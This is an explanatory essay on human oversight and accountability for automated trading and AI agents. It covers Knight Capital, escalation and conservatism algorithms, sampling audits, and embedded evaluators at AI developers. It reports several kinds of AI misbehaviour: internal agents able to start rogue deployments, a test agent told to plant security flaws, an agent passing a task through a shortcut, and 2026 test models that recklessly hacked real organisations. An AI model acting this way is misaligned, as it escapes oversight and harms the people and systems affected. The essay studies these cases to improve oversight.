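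Regulators soon dealt with the lack of coordination. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to halt trading in a share on every US market for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. This prevented orders from moving to an exchange that was still trading. Thresholds can also vary with the time of day. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists limits on falls of 7%, 13% and 20% for most of the trading day. In the hour after the stock market closes, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour triggers a two-minute pause.

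### Limits that stopped nothing

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had also set limits, but it hadn't connected them to anything that could stop its trading, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program, which was still on the missed server. An earlier change had disabled the old program's check for whether an order was complete, so on 1 August the server began filling the same orders over and over. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want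 and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The system kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to malfunction as well.

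The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop tied to the $2 million limit would have tripped in less than a second. A limit that tight might also have halted trading on normal days, since the account held other positions. But even a $500 million threshold for the whole firm would have stopped the trading in under four minutes.

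The failed repair also shows why people need instructions for responding to failures. Disconnecting the system first would have given the technicians time to find the fault, but Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect it.

### Plans, escalation and reversible actions

People can decide in advance how much an AI agent may do alone, even though few of the jobs they give agents can be reduced to one number, such as a price or a position.

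People can set limits in advance by approving an agent's whole plan instead of each action. Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new database. It proposes to copy the records, check the copy, switch the website over and delete the original. An engineer reads and approves the plan, and software then allows only actions that fit it. If the job takes 80 actions, approving each one at two minutes apiece would take her 2 hours and 40 minutes. She might read the plan in 15 minutes and spend most of that time on the deletion. People may also take plans more seriously, since Claude Code users refuse them far more often than single permission prompts.

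However, the plan the engineer approves may be vague or incomplete. "Check the copy" could mean comparing every record or just counting them, and halfway through the agent may find records that nobody had mentioned. Unless the software can recognise a departure from the plan and send the agent back to her, the agent may do work she hasn't approved.

With escalation, software handles routine actions and people see only uncertain or sensitive ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of a coding agent's actions, and anything sensitive went to a person. For the hundred agents in the earlier example, the same split would cut the number of reviewers from 200 to 20, but that number would still grow with the agents' activity. People would also not see the actions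 that the model approved confidently but wrongly.

Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, so blocking them doesn't depend on the automated reviewer. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking every step by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they are better evidence of how customers combine limits than of how well the limits work.

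Companies can also restrict an agent to reversible actions, which lengthens the time until harm is complete. The phone company's agent could suspend accounts and leave permanent cancellation to an employee. Deleted files could stay in a bin for 30 days, so even a slow overseer may be able to restore them if she checks in time. But software can't make every action reversible. Deleting a message from a company's server after the recipient has read it doesn't undo the message's effects. Some jobs also require an irreversible step, such as permanently deleting the old database, and a person can approve that step separately.

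### A guarantee about the rate of harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turn the idea of a safe fallback into an algorithm. People name a harmless default action for each situation, such as doing nothing, and choose α, the average rate of harm they will tolerate. The agent rates the usefulness U(a) of each possible action a. Several weaker overseers, which may be smaller AI models, also score each action, and the algorithm adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the default, a₀:

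Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The algorithm picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how cautious it is. It then observes the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts its caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where η controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. If harm comes more often than once in 20 actions, caution keeps growing until the agent falls back on the default.

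The main result is that after n actions the average harm is at most α + C/n. The constant C depends on how far λ must rise before the agent always chooses the default. If α is 5% and C is 10, the bound is 15% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It also holds with poor overseers, but they can make the agent overly cautious and the bound slower to tighten.

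Overman and Bayati tested this with a coding agent on 300 real software problems. In about half the cases, they secretly told it to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten overseers, each a call to a smaller model, saw every proposed change along with a few random files. With a 5% target, flawed solutions got through in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% when the algorithm ignored the overseers. But the agent solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without the constraint and 12.0% when it always used the default minimal attempt. The algorithm met its target mostly by giving up the better solutions.

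The algorithm also needs feedback on whether each action did harm. The researchers knew because they had asked for the flaws, but a company might discover a flaw months later or never. A limited delay only slows the algorithm down, but a flaw that nobody finds never affects λ. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent could destroy a company's only database on its first day and still meet a 5% target by the end of the year.

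### When an agent should ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an earlier paper on escalation, models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting. It assumes that a shared quantity, called the potential, tracks both players' incentives, so that when either player changes behaviour, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's expected reward. If the agent gains from the switch, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's expected reward changes by that amount plus a separate term for the agent's effect on her, which the theorem assumes doesn't fall when the agent asks less. A switch that benefits the agent therefore can't leave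 the human worse off.

Designers can meet both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one simulation, the large penalty was 50 and the small ones were 0.1 each. With these values, oversight that removes the danger in a single step raises the expected reward whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

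Overman and Bayati also built 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives vague instructions, such as to place someone's first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, with no amount given. After training, the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% at safe ones. But a language model played the human, so the result doesn't show how well tired people would respond when asked. The scenarios also specified which steps were risky, which nobody may know in real work. And the safeguard fails if the agent doesn't ask, whereas a hard limit works without the agent's cooperation.

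### Harm inside the limits

A preset limit works only if software can measure what it restricts and somebody has foreseen the danger. Knight had a rule that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price when the order arrived. It didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212. Even if it had applied, it could have let through millions of repeated trades at normal prices.

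Open-ended agents have many more ways to cause harm without breaking a rule. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails. The agent can't spend money or change records, and it may send at most 200 messages a day. One week, while staying within these limits, it wrongly tells forty tenants that they can't challenge a rent increase, and some of them miss the deadline for doing so. A rule against false legal advice would cover this case, but software would then have to recognise false legal advice, which takes the kind of judgement that simple limits were meant to make unnecessary.

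Limits on access and resources need less foresight than rules about behaviour. An agent without the password to a live database can't use that password to delete records, whether it has misread an instruction, followed a malicious email or acquired a bad goal. Knight, for example, lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after mistakenly using test data to generate live price quotes. It fixed that system, but the SEC later criticised it for making changes that would only stop the same problem from recurring. A cap on the firm's total exposure might have limited both losses without anyone having to predict either fault.

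Such caps must apply to the total, because a hundred agents that each stay under a $1,000 spending limit can still spend $100,000 together. Limits are most useful against large harms that depend on money or access an agent doesn't need. They help less when the harm comes through the access that makes the agent useful. The letting agency could prevent the bad advice by taking away the agent's email, but then the agent couldn't answer tenants.

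### Whether a preset limit is human intervention

A limit set in advance isn't intervention on its own, because intervention concerns a particular action. The manager who caps cancellations at 60 an hour has never seen the cancellation that her cap blocks. Herrmann likewise treats intervention as an unplanned, temporary exception to an automated process, which excludes a threshold that software applies as planned. The CFTC describes trading programs that follow parameters set in advance as often running "without human intervention", and it would be odd to call the same arrangement intervention just because the parameter limits or stops the program.

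A limit can, however, give a person time to intervene. The E-mini pause lasted five seconds, which was too short for most traders to do much, so software probably made most of the decisions during it. In a five-minute halt, a trader can read the news and decide whether to withdraw her order. The phone company's cap leads to intervention if an employee reviews the held cancellations and can reject them, but not if the agent simply carries on at the start of the next hour.

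## How accountability works and how far sampling can carry it

Knight Capital set a $2 million limit on an account but didn't link the limit to any system that could stop trading. Software could have enforced the limit, but only a body with power over the firm could hold it accountable for failing to enforce it, as the SEC did the following year.

### What a forum needs

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is about how European Union institutions answer to forums, but the same steps of explaining, questioning, judging and facing consequences apply to a phone company and its regulator.

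Each step can fail if something it needs is missing. An explanation needs records. If the phone company's agent logged only that it had closed an account, the company can't say why, and asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a record. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that the reasons a model gives for its past actions are often incomplete, or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. To ask good questions, the regulator needs access to the raw records and the staff, and enough expertise to ask how the agent matches names. A fair judgement needs independence, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and consequences need someone with the power to impose them.

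The forum doesn't have to be able to impose consequences itself. In many countries an ombudsman can't punish an agency, but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister in charge. Not every judgement has to end in a penalty, either. In Bovens's view, the possibility of consequences is enough to distinguish giving an account from merely releasing information.

A forum reviews conduct after the fact, so it does not have to meet the timing condition that so often defeats intervention. Knight's faulty trading lasted 45 minutes, but the SEC could spend months working out what had happened. A forum usually acts too late to prevent the harm it examines, but it can still affect what happens next, partly because, as Bovens notes, many organisations anticipate a bad judgement and change their conduct beforehand.

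### How many checks are enough

A forum can also work from a sample. Imagine that the phone regulator picks some of the agent's actions at random and an inspector checks each one. If a share f of the actions is faulty, and the inspector recognises a fault with probability s, then each check finds a fault with probability fs and finds nothing with probability 1 − fs. The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − fs)ⁿ. To find at least one fault with probability d, the regulator needs this chance to be no more than 1 − d, so

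n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − fs), rounded up.

For a 99% chance of finding at least one fault, at two minutes per check, this gives:

| Share of actions that are faulty | Chance that the inspector recognises a fault | Checks needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 90 | 3 |
| 5% | 20% | 459 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | about 46,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | about 230,000 | about 7,700 |

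*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives similar figures for a proposal that AI researchers should have to explain AI-written work to independent auditors. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

The formula doesn't include the total number of actions, so 90 checks are equally likely to reveal a given fault rate whether the agent takes 50,000 actions a day or 50 million, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Checking all 50,000 would occupy about 208 employees, while one inspector can find out in a morning that something is badly wrong. But she won't find most of the victims. At a fault rate of 5%, the agent makes 2,500 mistakes a day and her 90 checks will turn up four or five of them, so someone still has to search for the rest.

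Rare failures are much harder to find. When one action in 10,000 is faulty, the regulator needs about 500 times as many checks as when one in 20 is. If the rare failure is also catastrophic, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records, sampling is close to useless, because the first failure anyone finds may already have done the damage.

A weak inspector also makes sampling less informative, and a report of no faults doesn't show whether she is weak. Suppose she checks 459 actions and finds no faults. If she recognises every fault, the regulator can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions are faulty. If she recognises only one fault in five, the regulator can be 99% confident only that fewer than 5% are faulty.

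For some kinds of fault, s is zero, so no sample is large enough to catch them. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The researchers at first counted the task as a success, as would any inspector who looked only at final answers. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

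Checking an agent's work takes longer than checking its answer. In a study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an inspector would need half an hour just to read them, so 90 checks like this would take 45 hours instead of three. Sampling keeps the number of checks nearly constant as volume grows, but each check may still become slower as agents take on longer and harder tasks.

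### When the chance of detection deters

A company that expects to gain G by cutting a corner, and to lose P if someone finds out, has a financial reason to behave when

chance of detection × P > G.

If leaving out an address check saves the phone company $2 million a year and the penalty would be $10 million, the regulator needs a more than 20% chance of finding out to make the omission unprofitable. If 5% of actions are faulty, an inspector who recognises every fault needs five random checks to reach that chance, and one who recognises one fault in five needs 23. A large penalty can therefore make up for a small sample, but only up to what the company can pay. If the penalty were $1 million, cheating would be profitable even if the regulator were certain to detect it.

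The calculation assumes that one discovered fault leads to the penalty. Regulators usually have to tolerate some mistakes, so they may need a much larger sample to prove that a company makes too many. The calculation also assumes that somebody in the company weighs the risk and would be hurt by the penalty. A fine can't deter a mistake that nobody foresaw, though it may give the company a reason to look for mistakes. It may also give the company a reason to keep fewer records, unless the regulator punishes missing records too.

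### Inspections and complaints

A forum can wait for people to complain instead of inspecting routinely. In a 1984 article about how the US Congress supervises government agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called routine inspection "police patrols" and reliance on complaints "fire alarms".

Complaints are most useful when errors are rare, because random inspection then needs a very large sample to find one. If the phone company's agent takes 1.5 million actions a month and wrongly cuts off one customer in every 10,000 actions, it wrongly cuts off 150 customers a month. If a tenth of them complain, the regulator learns of 15 cases without inspecting anything, whereas it would need about 46,000 random checks to be almost sure of finding one. The customers find the errors themselves, and they have a strong interest in doing so.

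But people can only report harms they notice. A person without phone service knows that something is wrong, but if screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may get the same email as everyone else who was rejected and will probably never suspect a fault. People with little time or confidence may also put up with a harm that others would report. A regulator that relied on complaints alone might conclude that the hiring software was much safer than the phone company's agent.

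Inspectors can also use complaints to decide where to look. Suppose complaints show that trouble arises when two customers share a name, and that such cases make up 1% of the agent's actions but half of its faults. The fault rate among them is then one in 200, and 919 checks by a perfect inspector give a 99% chance of finding a fault. But these checks would miss the other half of the faults, which lie in cases nobody has thought to inspect. Bodkin and colleagues propose letting auditors follow signs of risk but choose some of their audits at random, which also allows a fair comparison from one year to the next.

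### Does accountability make people more careful?

People who expect to have to explain their decisions might check a machine's advice more thoroughly. Psychologists have tested this, mostly in simulated flying and similar tasks, with mixed results.

Skitka, in *Automation*, reports strong automation bias in an experiment that did not manipulate accountability. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to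 more events overall than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), so removing the aid would not have improved overall performance.

Accountability might reduce such errors without removing the aid. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the experiment hadn't caused that feeling. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

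Students have responded better to accountability. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only one other published experiment of this kind, apparently overlooking the research on pilots. That experiment also favoured accountability.

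An experimenter was present in both of those experiments, so Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. Expecting an interview changed three of the eleven measures, including how many resources players shared, but it didn't significantly change how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Nobody knows how long such effects last, and an employee who has approved an agent's work every day for a year may have stopped thinking about the auditor.

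Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), objects more broadly to drawing general lessons about oversight from highly stylised experiments. The objection is fair for experiments that used students in simulators. These experiments also tested individuals, whereas a regulator mainly wants to change how an organisation designs and staffs its systems. They offer modest support for telling reviewers that someone will question their decisions, and much less for relying on that knowledge to catch dangerous errors.

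### Blame without control

A forum must also decide who should answer. One wrongly cancelled account may involve a supplier that built the agent, a team that chose to match customers by name, a manager who cut the review staff, and the employee working the queue that night. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and says a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person for their own actions.

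Judging each person's own contribution seems fairest, but the forum must first find out what everyone did. The employee at the queue is the easiest to identify, because her name is on the approval. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in this position, "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person takes the blame for a failure that others shaped, which protects the system and those who chose it. The captain of the USS John McCain was in much the same position when the Navy charged him after a collision involving a badly designed steering display.

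Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid this by separating consequences for the organisation from consequences for its staff. Under their proposal, if researchers can't explain an important piece of work, their company must pause any release that depends on it until they can, but may not discipline them for failing. People who don't fear for their jobs are more likely to admit they don't understand something. But a careless researcher loses little personally, so the arrangement relies on managers, who want the release, to insist on better work.

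### Paperwork and liability

Accountability can also become mere paperwork. Bovens warns that too much emphasis on procedure can make an organisation less effective and less able to reflect on what it does. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* uses "procedural theater" to describe human oversight that exists in the workflow but is too thin to protect anyone.

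Code review in open-source AI projects may have become less thorough even where it is as frequent as before. Bodkin and colleagues studied changes to projects from 224 organisations, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. Among changes with no detectable use of AI, people reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and the first half of 2026. But their comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of the earlier level, and to 36% for changes made with AI. An auditor who only counted reviews of the non-AI changes would have missed the drop in comments.

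Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers paid less attention. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, and long, routine changes may need fewer comments per line. Automated tools may also have caught some problems before a person reviewed the code. To find out whether attention fell, an auditor would have to ask reviewers to explain what they had approved, or test them with planted faults.

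Companies can have reasons to prefer oversight that exists mostly on paper. Goldenfein argues that rules requiring human oversight give managers a way to balance efficiency against compliance and to decide where liability falls. The law may treat the human as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as one input in a supply chain, and each treatment lets a company organise work and responsibility differently. If the phone company asks an employee to approve each cancellation, it can say that a person decided, which may help it in a dispute even if she had only four seconds to look at the file.

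Not every company appoints reviewers in bad faith, and a clear division of liability can be valuable in itself. But a forum shouldn't accept a reviewer's approval as evidence that she scrutinized the file. It can ask how many files she handled that day, how often she refused one and whether anyone supported her when she did.

### Duties for builders and deployers

Passi and Singh argue that the people who use AI agents can't be solely responsible for overseeing them. Although OpenAI assured users in 2025 that they were always in control of ChatGPT's new agent, a user can't inspect steps that the builder's software didn't record or stop work that her employer hasn't authorized her to stop. The scientists in the fly laboratory found the agent's shortcut because they had records of its work, the expertise to judge them and time to read them.

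Passi and Singh therefore want builders to let users select part of an agent's output and trace the steps that produced it. Organisations that deploy agents should insist on access to logs and on independent review before they adopt an agent, rather than rely on the supplier's goodwill after something goes wrong. They should also decide who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or order it to repeat a task, and give those people time to do this. Under these proposals, staff might have to report a correct answer as an incident if the agent reached it by an improper method.

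The fieldwork supports the diagnosis better than the remedies, which Passi and Singh didn't test. It shows that oversight is hard even for experts. The scientists were evaluating agents, so they probably looked harder for faults than most users would, but they were still fooled at first.

Sharing the duty could also recreate the problem of many hands, with the builder and the deployer each blaming the other. Making one party responsible for each part of the work would help. For example, the supplier of the phone company's agent could be responsible for keeping complete logs, and the phone company for making sure someone reads them.

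### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Forums can fail too, so someone has to check them. Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes lack competence or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Fixed terms, independent courts and divided powers are based on distrust of people in office, and they can make it more reasonable for citizens to trust the system as a whole.

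Laux applies this mainly to public bodies, through six principles. An institution should justify its use of AI and show that its overseers can do their job. Auditors should serve for limited periods, and groups should make some of the decisions that individuals now make. No overseer should hold unchecked power, people should be able to challenge failures of oversight, and the public should be able to see how oversight works, including the results of any tests of overseers. If the phone regulator planted known faults in its inspectors' samples and published how many they caught, the public could estimate s, at least for that kind of fault.

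The principles can conflict. Auditors who depend on a company for repeat business may go easy on it, so Laux favours rotating them, but a new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Bodkin and colleagues think a compulsory audit by someone the company didn't choose strongly protects against conflicts of interest, and they also want an outside body to oversee the auditors.

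Laux compares group decisions to a jury, where twelve people are harder to corrupt than one. But groups improve competence less if their members make the same mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

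Even if two inspectors' mistakes are independent, having both check the same actions may waste effort. Two inspectors who each recognise one fault in five will together recognise 36% of faults. If 5% of actions are faulty, they need to examine 254 actions, or 508 checks in total, for a 99% chance of finding at least one fault. If they checked different actions, 459 checks would be enough. Pairing them makes more sense when the regulator fears that one might take a bribe, or when each decision matters individually.

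Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives where they apply, but is less certain about their effect on competence, which rotation may even reduce. A regulator can replace an inspector who has grown too friendly with the phone company, but the replacement still has to understand how the agent matches names.

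## Who examines AI developers, and what the 2026 incidents showed

The main examiners of the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, are private organisations and the European Commission. The private organisations come in at a developer's invitation. The Commission, which gained powers over developers in August 2026, can examine them without one.

An AI developer is harder to examine than the phone company. When the phone company's agent makes a mistake, a customer loses service and can complain. But a developer may train a model for months and use it internally before any customer sees it, so outsiders may not know there is anything to complain about. How much an examiner can do depends on who chose the examiner, what it is allowed to see and publish, and what it can compel the developer to do.

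### METR's pilot with four developers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

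METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

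The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse problems are more likely to withdraw, the published picture is too favourable.

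METR acknowledges that it also left out some unflattering claims to keep good relations with the companies, though these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. For the same reason, it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer or a legislator might have wanted.

An examiner invited by a developer can still criticise it. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. A staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR questioned the company, published its criticisms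 and expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, but it could not have forced a revision.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. The team has six people and uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

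*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic chose METR and can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, but can't veto publication. Two days before the announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

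METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, showed the effect of the redaction right. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

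In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, an assessment the public would not have learned from Anthropic alone.

The two versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would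 have told readers more than "less than two". Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that correction without access to the private version, and because of the redactions, other outsiders mostly have to take METR's judgements on trust.

Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including Accenture, a consulting company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, although it believes pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code of any Anthropic customer.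 Anthropic's own criteria for an evaluator include financial and operational independence, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets them.

### OpenAI's shorter pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work is essential. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI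 formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work.

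The nonprofit research lab Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

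Transluce's agreement gives it access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but doesn't let it publish results about such models. This restriction matters because the most prominent incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers hadn't released to the public, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. Transluce might find a serious problem in such a model and be unable to tell anyone outside OpenAI and its governing foundation.

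The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears unresolved disputes about access. Transluce can therefore take its findings and access disputes above the executives, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the terms.

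### What the European Commission can compel

The European Commission doesn't depend on a developer's consent in this way. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

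Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. It must protect trade secrets, so it may also know more than it can publish, but it can still act on what it knows. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If skipping a safety check saved that developer €100 million, a one-in-six chance of the full fine would offset the saving.

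These powers centre on models that providers put on the market, but some of the greatest risks arise during development. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the 2026 incidents made the scope of that exemption a practical question. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether such testing includes a test that was supposed to be sealed off and wasn't.

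### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

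Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The UK government's testers reported a separate incident involving Claude.

Other companies had similar failures. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents were behind a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

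**Intervention.** In all of these cases, the models got into real systems before anyone stopped them, and speed was probably only part of the problem. Testers hope to see successful break-ins during a security test, so someone who believed the test was sealed off from real systems had no reason to be alarmed by one. The false belief that misled the models could therefore also have kept an overseer from noticing anything wrong.

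Anthropic's tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, a preset limit that should have worked without anyone having to notice a problem, but the isolation wasn't working. Like Knight Capital's $2 million threshold, the limit was planned but not enforced by the running system. Staff could have found the misconfiguration by checking before each test that the test machine couldn't reach an outside address.

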